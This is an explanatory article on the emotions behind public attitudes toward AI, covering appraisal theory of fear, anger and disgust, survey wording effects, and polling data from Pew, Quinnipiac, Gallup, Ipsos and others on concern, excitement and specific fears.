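# Fear, disgust and indifference in public attitudes toward AI

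## Emotions, attitudes and how surveys measure them

Public attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) are people's views and feelings about the technology, including whether they welcome it, worry about it, object to it or barely think about it. Pollsters, psychologists and political scientists study these attitudes mostly through surveys. Much of that work counts how many people are for or against AI, and a smaller body of research examines what they feel. Feelings matter because two people can oppose the same use of AI for reasons that call for different responses. Proof that it was safe would reassure someone who fears it, but not someone who finds it repellent.

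Researchers use *attitude* for a person's overall favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, and *discrete emotion* for a specific feeling, such as fear, anger or disgust, rather than a general good or bad mood. Someone can hold a low opinion of AI for years and feel nothing about it on most days. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) distinguish what people think about a thing from how they feel about it and what they do, and warn against inferring one from another. In the database they draw on, which covers 189 studies of public opinion from 2014 to 2023, 88% of the questions dealt with knowledge, beliefs and evaluations, 7% with behaviour and only 4% with emotions. There has therefore been little data on whether the public is afraid of AI rather than merely critical of it.

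Psychologists disagree about what an emotion is, but Roseman (2025), in *An Emotion System Theory to address gaps in Affective Intelligence Theory*, finds a fair amount of agreement about its parts: thoughts and feelings, bodily changes, expressions, an urge to act and a goal. A frightened person thinks about danger, feels cold, wants to freeze or run, and aims to reach safety. An angry person thinks about injustice, feels hot, wants to attack, and aims to make somebody behave differently. Both states are unpleasant, so a pollster who records only "negative feeling" can't tell them apart.

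Fear and anger are worth distinguishing because they can affect judgments of risk in opposite ways. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and riskier choices, more like happy people than fearful ones. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, a study of 973 Americans after the attacks of September 11, found that fear raised estimates of risk and plans for precautions, while anger lowered both. However, Chambers (2024), in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, judged that a later replication gave mixed support to the wider theory. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (2025), by the replication team, also reports that hope did not behave as the theory requires. It is therefore risky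 to infer an emotion's effects from the theory without checking them.

Moods also complicate measurement. An emotion usually has an object, whereas a mood has none or, on one view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has the whole world as its object. A gloomy respondent may give gloomy answers about AI that they would also have given about an unrelated subject.

### What should change each feeling

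An *appraisal* is the judgement about a situation that gives rise to an emotion. The psychologist Magda Arnold, who began the systematic study of appraisals in 1960, proposed that people judge a situation as good or bad, present or absent, and easy or hard to attain or avoid. Fear comes from judging a thing bad, not here yet, and hard to avoid. The same announcement about AI can frighten one reader and delight another because they judge it differently.

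Roseman's version adds an important distinction for AI, between things that are unwanted because they block a goal and things that are unwanted in themselves. People get angry at an obstacle when they feel able to do something about it, since pressure might shift it. They feel disgust at something inherently offensive, and want it gone because they have nothing to gain from pressure.

*Fear* is the response to an uncertain future harm. *Disgust* is revulsion at something that feels contaminating or degrading, with an urge to keep away from it. *Excitement* is pleasurable anticipation of what a technology may bring, and *indifference* is having little feeling either way. Excitement is the least settled of these because it is not among Roseman's seventeen emotions, though Roseman suggests it as a possible addition. Its row in the table below is based partly on hope, the nearest emotion on the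 list.

| Feeling | Judgement behind it | What it prompts | What should change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Something bad may happen and I can do little about it | Avoiding the danger, seeking protection | Evidence that the harm is less likely, or more control over it |
| Anger | Someone is causing this and I can make them stop | Confronting, blaming, punishing | Redress, or learning that the harm was accidental or justified |
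| Disgust | This is foul or degrading in itself | Keeping away, getting rid of it | Very little; proof of safety does not meet the objection |
| Excitement | Something good may be on its way | Planning for it, trying it out | Disappointment, or a cost that nobody had mentioned |
| Indifference | This has nothing to do with me | Nothing | Almost any news that touches the person's own life |

A researcher can test the table's predictions by giving people new information about AI and surveying them again. Fear should fall if people learn that the risk has fallen, disgust should persist, and almost any new information should reduce indifference, though these predictions can fail for different reasons.

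People sometimes stay afraid of something after they stop believing it is dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who judges that flying is not dangerous but still fears it. Roseman points out that intense fear also narrows attention to threats. This makes reassurance harder to take in. The reassurance may also address the wrong danger. Evidence that a medical AI rarely errs won't reassure a radiographer who is afraid of losing a job to it.

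The main evidence that disgust persists comes from Russell and Giner-Sorolla's *Bodily-Moral Disgust*. It cites an older experiment in which sterilisation did not make people more willing to drink juice that had touched a cockroach. In Russell and Giner-Sorolla's own study, participants read about an offence such as eating or kicking a dog, rated their anger and disgust, and listed circumstances that might change their moral judgement. When they rated everything again, imagining that those circumstances held, their anger changed but their disgust did not. A companion experiment, reported in *Moral anger, but not moral disgust, responds to intentionality* (Russell and Giner-Sorolla, 2011), used different versions of a story about eating meat. Readers' anger depended on whether the eater caused harm and meant to, while their disgust depended on whether the meat was human.

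Russell and Giner-Sorolla, however, expect disgust to be hard to change mainly when someone breaks a norm about the body, such as a taboo on food or sex. Elsewhere it tends to occur with anger and to be as flexible as anger is. An AI system that screens job applicants breaks no bodily norm, so there is less reason to expect disgust at most uses of AI to persist. Even bodily disgust may be somewhat flexible. In the pilot for *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger*, volunteers rated stories with identical revolting details as more disgusting when somebody was responsible for what happened. Earlier work summarised in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* found disgust "sticky" and hard to extinguish, but people also report that an episode of it is fairly short, presumably ending once the offending thing is out of sight.

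Indifference looks like the easiest state to shift, but on Roseman's account new information will shift it only if people see some change that bears on their goals. A letter from an employer about AI will probably affect an indifferent person, but a new benchmark record will not.

People can oppose AI regardless of its consequences without being disgusted by it. One reason is *moralization*, the process by which people come to see a preference or practical matter as a question of right and wrong. Surveys usually detect it through *consequence insensitivity*, also called absolutist opposition, in which people say they would still oppose something even if it proved safe and beneficial. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports a pair of studies covering four uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose the technology, but most of those who opposed it said they would do so even if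 it proved safe and beneficial. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), a blog post about the research, calls consequence insensitivity "the hallmark of moral conviction" and treats opponents who give several weak reasons as people who are feeling rather than thinking. The first claim is sounder than the second, because a person can hold a rule without strong emotion. Oldemburgo de Mello, the psychologist who led the studies, accepts that a principled objection to AI could be reasonable but questions whether it is.

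### Four people who turn down an AI therapist

Suppose a clinic offers an AI therapist to four patients and all of them say no. Marta is afraid it will miss the signs of a crisis. Tom feels revulsion at the thought of telling a machine about his mother's death and hearing it offer condolences. Priya feels no revulsion, but she believes that we owe people in distress the company of another person and that handing them over to software is wrong. Joe sleeps badly but has never thought of therapy as something for him, and he throws away the clinic's leaflet.

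A year later the clinic writes again. Trials have found the AI therapist safe and as effective as a human one for insomnia and other problems. Marta asks what happens if she calls it in a panic at three in the morning. She likes the answer and books a session. Joe sees the word "insomnia" and wants to know more. Tom is glad that it helps people but still cannot bear the idea. Priya replies that she never doubted it would work.

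A yes-or-no poll would have recorded four refusals before the letter and two after it, but it would not have distinguished Tom from Priya. Asking whether it is all right for other people to use the thing would separate them. Tom can say yes, as long as he doesn't have to watch, while Priya has to say no. Russell and Giner-Sorolla make much the same distinction between people who only want a disgusting practice kept out of sight and people who think it is wrong even in private.

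### What a survey can pick up

Pollsters question a sample and generalise to a population, which works only if the sample is *representative*, meaning it resembles the population in the ways that matter. The surest way to get one is to draw a probability sample, in which everyone has a known chance of selection. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). That is about 3 percentage points either way with 1,000 respondents and nearly 10 with 100, a realistic number of nurses or teachers in a general poll.

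The formula covers only chance error. Dreksler and colleagues report that of 112 studies of opinion on AI, 18% used probability samples, 39% recruited online and used quotas or weights to correct the balance, and 43% recruited online without either. Online recruitment may matter more for AI than for most subjects, because people who dislike computers are presumably the hardest to recruit for paid online surveys.

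The most common format is the agree/disagree scale. Respondents see a statement such as "AI makes me uneasy" and choose among, say, five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Averaging several such items gives a steadier measure than using one, yet about two-thirds of the questions in the database stood alone. The middle answer is hard to interpret, because a person who ticks "neither" may be indifferent, may not know, or may be *ambivalent*, holding favourable and unfavourable feelings about the same thing at once. Only 11% of the questions offered "don't know", and without that option people often invent a view. Ipsos, a polling company, regularly includes a fictitious politician in its polls, and in 2022 about 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about this person.

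Ambivalence is harder to measure when a question forces a choice between two feelings. If a survey asks whether AI makes people more excited or more concerned, someone who feels both intensely and someone who feels neither will both answer "equally". Asking for a separate rating of each feeling would distinguish them, because the first person would score high on both and the second low on both. Questions about risks and benefits have the same problem. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2023 British survey in which 28% of adults saw more risk than benefit in AI and 14% saw more benefit than risk. A headline could fairly report that pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one, but it would omit the largest group, the 43% who thought the risks and benefits were about equal. That figure doesn't show how many of them were ambivalent and how many were indifferent.

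A strong answer does not mean that someone thinks about the subject often. *Salience* is how much an issue is on people's minds compared with other issues, and a questionnaire about AI temporarily raises the salience of AI. Earlier questions also affect the answers to later ones. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a question about crime rates that changes how safe people then say they feel.

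Most research on emotion depends on people naming what they feel, but they do not always distinguish between emotion words. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, people reported more of every negative emotion in the study, including fear and sadness, in response to events they judged morally worse. "Disgusted" is especially ambiguous. Psychologists dispute whether people who use it to describe their reaction to dishonesty or injustice mean disgust or anger, and Gutierrez, Giner-Sorolla and Vasiljevic found evidence for both in *Just an Anger Synonym?*. Facial expressions are not a reliable alternative, since according to Roseman only 10 to 30% of people who say they are surprised show the well-known expression of surprise.

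A better remedy is to ask about the other parts of the emotion, especially what the person wants to happen. Someone who wants safeguards is probably afraid, while someone who wants AI removed even with safeguards probably is not. These answers are still self-reports. When opponents of AI tell a researcher that no benefit would ever change their minds, they are predicting how they would react to conditions they have not experienced, and people can overestimate or underestimate how much their views would change.

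## Concern, excitement and mixed feelings in opinion polls

In recent polls, more Americans are uneasy about AI than enthusiastic about it, but the share who are enthusiastic varies widely. It was 9% in one June 2026 poll and 48% in another, mostly because the questions differed.

The lower figure comes from the longest series, which the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, began in 2021. Pew asks US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The table below combines Pew's results for all adults, from *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), with those for adults under 30, from *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*.

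| Survey | More concerned | Equally | More excited | Under-30s more concerned | Under-30s more excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 25% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 19% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 17% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 19% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 14% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 11% |

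Among all adults, almost all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT gained a mass audience. Concern has since stayed between 50% and 52%, and changes that small mean little when the latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew changed its wording after the first survey, in 2021, which asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. That sounds less threatening than AI does now, but the change of wording can't explain the rise, because concern was nearly the same in 2022 under the new wording as it had been in 2021 under the old.

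Overall concern has stayed flat since 2023 because opposite changes in two age groups cancelled out. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. It barely changed among people over 65. They were 19 points more likely than the under-30s to be mainly concerned in 2023, but only 4 points more likely by 2026. The view that AI worries older people and excites younger ones no longer fits the United States.

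### Asking about each feeling separately

Pew's question records excitement only when it outweighs concern, so Pew counts someone who is very excited but slightly more concerned as "more concerned than excited", along with people who aren't excited at all.

Other pollsters ask about the two feelings separately. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% said they were very or somewhat excited. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults, in which 61% agreed they felt anxious about the rise of AI and 48% agreed they were excited about the possibilities it brings to their lives. Verasight finished its interviews three days before Pew started, so events can hardly explain the gap between Verasight's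 48% and Pew's 9%.

Each pair of figures adds up to more than 100%, so some people must be both concerned and excited. The share who are both is at least the sum of the two figures minus 100%, which is 80 + 35 − 100 = 15% for Quinnipiac and 61 + 48 − 100 = 9% for Verasight. These minimums hold however the two feelings are related, though sampling error could move each by a few points.

The true figures are probably higher than these minimums. The overlap can't exceed the smaller group, so it is at most 35% in Quinnipiac's poll and 48% in Verasight's. If concern and excitement were unrelated, the overlap would be 28% in Quinnipiac's poll (0.80 × 0.35) and 29% in Verasight's (0.61 × 0.48). Presumably concerned people are somewhat less likely than others to be excited, which would put the real numbers below that. But even the minimum for Quinnipiac means that at least 15 of the 35 percentage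 points who were excited, over two-fifths, were also concerned.

That explains much of the gap between 35% and Pew's 9%. Excited people who are also concerned will often choose "equally" or "more concerned" when Pew asks them to compare the two feelings.

Verasight's higher figure for excitement has other likely causes. It offered no middle answer, so people with a mild or uncertain view had to choose a side. It also asked about the two feelings in relation to different things, the rise of AI and the possibilities for the respondent's own life. A person can look forward to a better translation app and still dislike where the technology is going. Wording may also have affected a figure Google reported around the start of 2026, when 33% of Americans were more excited about AI's possibilities than concerned about its risks. Like Pew, Google compared the two feelings, but the mention of possibilities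 may have brought some to mind.

Gallup, another American polling company, ran into the same problem when it designed questions for a survey of more than 140 countries. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Interviewers asked whether AI made them feel more hopeful or more worried about the future, and many wouldn't choose. An Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African businessman proudly called ChatGPT his fifteenth employee, but he worried about job losses in his country and feared that a machine that knew how people think might kill them. A British participant was fairly calm about their own prospects but worried about people starting their careers. Gallup replaced the question with a series of yes-or-no questions about separate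 feelings.

### Mixed feelings and knowledge of AI

Quinnipiac's data suggest that mixed feelings aren't a sign that people haven't thought much about AI. The poll asked people how much they felt they knew about AI, and the same arithmetic works at each level of knowledge they reported.

| Says they know about AI | Excited | Concerned | Very concerned | Share who feel both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
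| A great deal | 44% | 79% | 50% | 23% to 44% |
| A good amount | 44% | 83% | 39% | 27% to 44% |
| Just some | 37% | 83% | 35% | 20% to 37% |
| Hardly anything | 12% | 70% | 31% | 0% to 12% |

In the bottom row, at most 12% of people had both feelings, even if everyone who was excited was also concerned. In every other row, at least 20% had both. Mixed feelings are therefore more common among people who think they know something about AI, although the groups are small (about 14% of the sample claimed to know a great deal) and people sometimes misjudge how much they know.

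Knowing more about AI seems to go with stronger feelings about it, both positive and negative, so it is too simple to say that familiarity reassures people. Those who say they know the most (top row) are among the most likely to be excited, but 36% of them are not excited at all, and half are very concerned, a larger share than in any other group.

### What survives a change of wording

Because these results are so sensitive to phrasing, it makes sense to look for findings that appear under several phrasings. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, for Our World in Data, a research publication that Roser founded. All five surveys used random sampling, and Roser left out polls that anyone could sign up to answer. In all five, more people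 answered negatively than positively.

The size of the gap between negative and positive views of AI varies from poll to poll. Pew found nearly six people who were mainly concerned for each one who was mainly excited. Quinnipiac, asking a different question, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. One reason for the difference is that Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose. Roser notes that the positive share was just 9% in both Pew's and Gallup's surveys. A headline can safely report that critics outnumber enthusiasts, but the claim that only one American in eleven is enthusiastic about AI depends on which answers the poll offered.

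Several polls also find that strong feelings about AI are mostly negative. Ipsos found that 17% of Americans called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned and 6% were very excited. Even Verasight, whose overall figures look balanced, found that 23% strongly disagreed that they were excited and 12% strongly agreed. Politicians and companies hear most from people with strong feelings, so this imbalance may matter more than the balance among everyone else.

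Concern outweighs excitement in both major US parties. In Pew's latest survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only about one in ten in each party was more excited than concerned.

Roser's comparison is better evidence of attitudes than of emotions, though, because respondents to questions such as Quinnipiac's and Ipsos's judge AI rather than report how they feel about it.

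### Richer countries, more worry

The American mood is unusual. Worldwide, nervousness and excitement about AI are now nearly equal, and the same people often have both feelings, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026). Since 2022, Ipsos has asked people in many countries whether "products and services using artificial intelligence" make them nervous and, separately, excited. Measuring the overlap requires individual respondents' answers, because if about half of people are nervous and about half are excited, the two groups could overlap completely or not at all.

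Opinion is evenly split across the world, but not in every country. The Social Science Research Council's summary of the results, *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026), reports that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more excited, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In Britain, for example, Ipsos' *The British reserve* puts excitement at 29% and nervousness at 62%, compared with average nervousness of 50% across 32 countries.

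The global trend resembles Pew's in its timing. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), charts the earlier Ipsos surveys. Nervousness rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and was 52% again in 2025. The list of countries changed, but the rise matches the American one closely enough in timing to suggest a common cause. The obvious candidate is the arrival of ChatGPT.

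The AI Index also contains good evidence that excitement and nervousness are not two ends of one scale, because both can rise at once. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise anywhere, and excitement rose by 2 points. Worldwide, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59% in a year when nervousness also rose slightly.

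Gallup's new survey, which asked about each feeling in a separate yes-or-no question, gives the most positive results. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presents the first 37 countries, and *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of them, all but the United States, Egypt and Palestine. But in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covered 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned.

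Gallup and Pew studied different sets of countries, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reports that curiosity was by far the most common feeling in Gallup's survey. Gallup counts curiosity as positive, and Pew doesn't ask about it. Curiosity is weaker than excitement, since people can be curious about something they expect to do harm. Gallup also asked only people who had heard of AI about their feelings. In a poor country, those people are presumably younger and better educated than the rest of the population, and perhaps more hopeful.

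Within this mostly positive picture, Gallup found that wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tended to worry more about the future, a pattern it called the "Paradox of the Worried West". In the United States, 74% of people said AI made them feel worried, as did 64% of people in Canada who had heard of AI. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), Diego-Rosell said that the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also ranked near the top for worry, and that the pattern appeared to be "a uniquely Western phenomenon".

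*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), a Pew survey covering 37 countries, finds concern about AI especially widespread where incomes are high. But the polls don't show that worry is unique to rich Western countries. Two of the three countries where negative feelings prevailed in Gallup's survey are in the Middle East, and Gallup had no results yet for Germany or France. In Pew's 2025 survey, Brazil was among the countries where about half of adults were more concerned than excited. Wealth and heavy use don't produce worry by themselves, since Singapore had the highest share of daily users in Gallup's survey, 46%, and 89% of its people reported positive feelings.

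### Do people who use AI like it more?

Within a country, people who use AI more generally view it more favorably. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that the most frequent users in the United States, a small group, had highly positive opinions of AI. Gallup also found across its survey that frequent users trusted AI more and worried about it less. The difference was modest in the United States, where 68% of daily users were worried, 6 points below the national figure.

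In an American survey, Gallup (2025) found that people who often use AI were more positive than others about its effect on medical diagnosis and treatment, but more negative about its effect on the spread of misinformation. Perhaps frequent users have a better idea of how easily these systems produce plausible falsehoods.

Nobody knows how much of the link between using AI and feeling positive about it comes from use itself. Trying AI may make people less worried about it, or people who are less worried may be more likely to try it. Diego-Rosell calls this the biggest unanswered question in Gallup's data, and surveying each person only once can't answer it.

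The trend over time gives some reason to doubt that using AI does much to reassure people. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans in Quinnipiac's polls who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had never used it fell from 33% to 27%. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Using AI may still have softened new users' views, but if so, something else, such as news about jobs, outweighed that effect by making people in general more negative.

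The same reasoning explains how users can be less worried than non-users in every country while worry is more common in countries with more users. Suppose that in one country half the population uses AI daily, and 60% of users and 80% of non-users are worried, so 70% of the population is worried. In a second country, a fifth of the population uses AI daily, and 30% of users and 45% of non-users are worried, so 42% of the population is worried. Users are less worried than non-users in both countries, but worry is much more common in the country with more users. Its users are twice as likely to be worried as users in the other country, for reasons unrelated to how often people use AI.

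The reasons in real countries are harder to identify. Diego-Rosell suggests that people who are already worried or stressed may carry those feelings over to AI. This might apply to Americans as well as to Egyptians and Palestinians, but Gallup's data can't separate general worry from worry about AI itself. The kind of person who uses AI may also change as it spreads. Most early users choose to use it, while later users include people whose employers expect them to, and who have less reason to be pleased.

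Whether rich countries use AI more depends on whom researchers count. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that 27.5% of working-age people in developed countries used generative AI in early 2026, against 15.4% in developing ones. But a University of Melbourne survey of employees, described in the AI Index, found that more than 80% in India, China and Nigeria regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. The survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and well educated. Its heavy users live in optimistic countries, whereas Microsoft's figures show more use in worried ones. Since most Nigerians are not office workers with good internet access, Microsoft's figures are the better guide to whole populations.

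### What "concern" leaves out

Almost anyone with a doubt about AI can agree that they are "concerned", which makes the word hard to interpret. It can mean that they are frightened, that they are angry at the companies involved, or that they feel no particular emotion but think the law needs updating. More than half of the concerned people in Quinnipiac's poll were only "somewhat" concerned. When YouGov, a polling company, asked people in 17 markets how they felt about AI's growing role in daily life, more described themselves as cautious (22%), which may only mean careful, than as concerned (17%).

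In polls, "concern" is most likely to hide anger. In 2026 Gallup asked members of Generation Z in the United States about several feelings by name. According to California Insider's *Gen Z Americans Grow More Skeptical and Angry About AI, Survey Finds*, 42% said AI made them anxious, about the same as a year earlier, but 31% said it made them angry, up 9 points. Excitement fell from 36% to 22% and hope from 27% to 18%. The share of under-30s who told Pew they were more concerned than excited rose by 8 points between its 2025 and 2026 surveys, which readers would probably have taken as growing fear if they had seen only Pew's results. The samples differ, so the two results can't be combined with confidence, but together they suggest that young Americans have become angrier and less hopeful more than they have become more afraid.

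Some of the concern about AI may be disapproval that would persist even if AI performed better. Quinnipiac asked people to imagine proof that an AI tool read medical scans more accurately than a human. 81% wanted both the AI and a human, 14% wanted the human alone and 3% wanted the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributed this to lack of trust. That may be right for people who didn't believe the premise. But some of the 14% may have accepted that the human would make more mistakes and still wanted a human, either because a doctor can be held responsible or because they think a machine should not do the job.

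Disgust is even harder to find in these polls. Pew and Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern, and Verasight asked about excitement and anxiety, so a respondent who found AI repulsive could only report a milder feeling.

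## Fear of AI and what it is about

People who tell a pollster that AI concerns them may have different dangers in mind. A truck driver might expect a machine to take over the route, while someone else might have heard about scammers who clone a child's voice and call the parents for money.

The newest American figures come from three polls in September 2026, when leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. Quinnipiac University ran one. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults for another, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises the findings. The news organisation Politico surveyed more than 2,000 people for the third, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports the results. For Britain, ITPro's *British public deeply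 fearful of AI* covers a King's College London survey from May 2026. GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, which provides the best figure on relationships.

| Subject | What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own job | Very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 30% of employed Americans | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 |
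| Jobs in general | AI is likely to reduce the number of job opportunities | 70% of Americans | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 |
| Jobs in general | AI will lead to widespread unemployment | 57% of Britons | King's College London, in ITPro |
| Misuse by people | More concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing so | 52% of Americans | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |
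| Loss of control | More concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity | 33% of Americans | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |
| Loss of control | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% of Americans | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |
| Loss of control | At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds of Americans | Politico, in Landymore |
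| Loss of control | Government should make human control of AI a high priority | About 80% of Americans | AP-NORC, in Labow |
| Relationships | Afraid that AI will replace in-person relationships | 66% of Americans | Reuters/Ipsos, in GovTech |
| AI in general | Afraid of AI | 41% of Britons | King's College London, in ITPro |

September's alarming news seems to have had little effect on people's general outlook on AI. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. Fears about human survival in particular may still have risen.

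### Other people's jobs and one's own

Americans are much more likely to predict that AI will cause job losses than to worry about losing their own job. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, the gap was widest among Generation Z, 81% of whom expected fewer job opportunities, while only 26% of those with a job were concerned that AI might make it obsolete.

Those two questions have different subjects, and one is about what people expect while the other is about how they feel. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, made a fairer comparison by asking over 1,500 workers nearly identical questions. According to EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, 42% called AI a threat to the availability or quality of jobs. Only 24% called it a threat to their own career, fewer than the 31% who saw it as an opportunity for themselves.

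EIG notes that people often rate their own position more highly than the wider economy. This optimism is not necessarily wishful thinking. If AI eliminated one job in ten, people who had predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would nine-tenths of the workers who had felt safe. Workers are also becoming less confident, with the share of employed Americans concerned about their own job rising from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026.

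The same gap appears when the question covers all of AI's effects. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes research and tools on reasoning, surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025. Travis M.'s *Study Report* found that 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. Much of what polls record is therefore concern for other people. This concern can still be fear, as when a parent worries about a teenager's choice of career, but it can also be a fairly detached opinion about the labour market.

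### Misuse and loss of control

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans worried more about human misuse of AI and 33% worried more about autonomous AI. People had to pick one, so the 33% excludes anyone who worries about autonomous AI but worries more about misuse. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on another September poll, also reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people.

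Clearer Thinking had participants rate 16 possible problems separately, rather than choose between them. The problems appeared in random order, and the scale ran from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The three highest-rated problems were misinformation, scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control, all of which involve people using AI against other people. Job losses came fourth. Superintelligence and handing decisions over to AI ranked lower, though most of the differences were small. The possibility that AI systems themselves suffer came last by a wide margin.

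Loss of control was the public's main fear in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built an interactive website on which 330 Americans, representative of the population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics, recorded what they feared and hoped for from AI. These participants saw few benefits. The researchers compared their answers with the views of 100 people whom *Time* magazine had named the most influential in AI in 2023. This group saw many benefits and talked a good deal about regulation. Its younger members, academics and non-billionaires were closer to public opinion than the rest, but influential women and people of colour often disagreed with the women and people of colour in the public sample.

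The comparison is uneven because members of the public answered questions about their fears, whereas the researchers took the influencers' views from magazine interviews, which *Time*'s reporters had tailored to each person's achievements. Someone interviewed about a successful product will naturally mention its benefits. Regulation is also a remedy rather than a fear, and a person who calls for it may well fear losing control. Moreira and colleagues suggest that the influencers stress regulation to draw attention away from making money, but the interviews can't establish that motive.

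AP-NORC's result on human control is weaker evidence of fear than its size suggests. People can think human control of AI is important without fearing AI, just as they can think brakes are important without fearing cars. The 64% who told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast are not necessarily afraid of it either. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) includes an interview about the poll with Kelly Opp, a Republican of retirement age from Albuquerque, who has several worries about AI but says its speed "doesn't really bother" her.

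### Skills and relationships

Opp worries that AI will make people lazy and leave them with fewer personal connections. Many Americans seem to share these worries. Elon University's *Poll* asked adults how AI would affect 12 human capacities over the next ten years, including social and emotional intelligence. For each capacity, more people expected harm than improvement.

Concern about this kind of loss is harder to describe as fear, because the loss would happen gradually and the person losing a skill might not notice or mind. Someone who says that AI will make people lazy is often talking about other people, and may feel disapproval rather than dread. On average, Clearer Thinking's participants were at least "somewhat concerned" about people forming relationships with AI and about people passing off its work as their own, but neither was among their top four concerns.

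### How psychologists measure anxiety about AI

Psychologists who study these fears usually call them *AI anxiety*. *Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety among employees in the age of innovation* (Alsudays, 2026) concludes from earlier definitions that the term covers both a judgement about what AI may do and a feeling of fear, worry or distress about it. This breadth is useful, but it means that a high score for AI anxiety can come mostly from the judgement rather than the feeling.

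A widely used questionnaire is the AI Anxiety Scale, which Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang published in 2022. It has 21 statements, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. The statements fall into four groups:

| Part of the scale | Items | What a typical item says |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | Learning to use AI products makes me anxious |
| Job replacement | 6 | I am afraid that AI will replace someone's job |
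| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | I am afraid that AI may get out of control and malfunction |
| AI configuration | 3 | I find humanoid robots scary |

"Sociotechnical blindness" originally meant forgetting that people design and run AI systems, but its items also cover ordinary misuse. The job-replacement group also includes fears that AI will make people lazy and dependent, so a high score on it may not reflect any worry about employment.

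People with similar total scores can be anxious about different things. A nurse who dreads learning new software but has no other worry about AI might answer 7 to the eight learning items and 1 to the other thirteen, for a total of 69. A colleague who is mildly uneasy about everything might answer 3 throughout, for a total of 63. A training course might remove most of the nurse's anxiety but very little of the colleague's.

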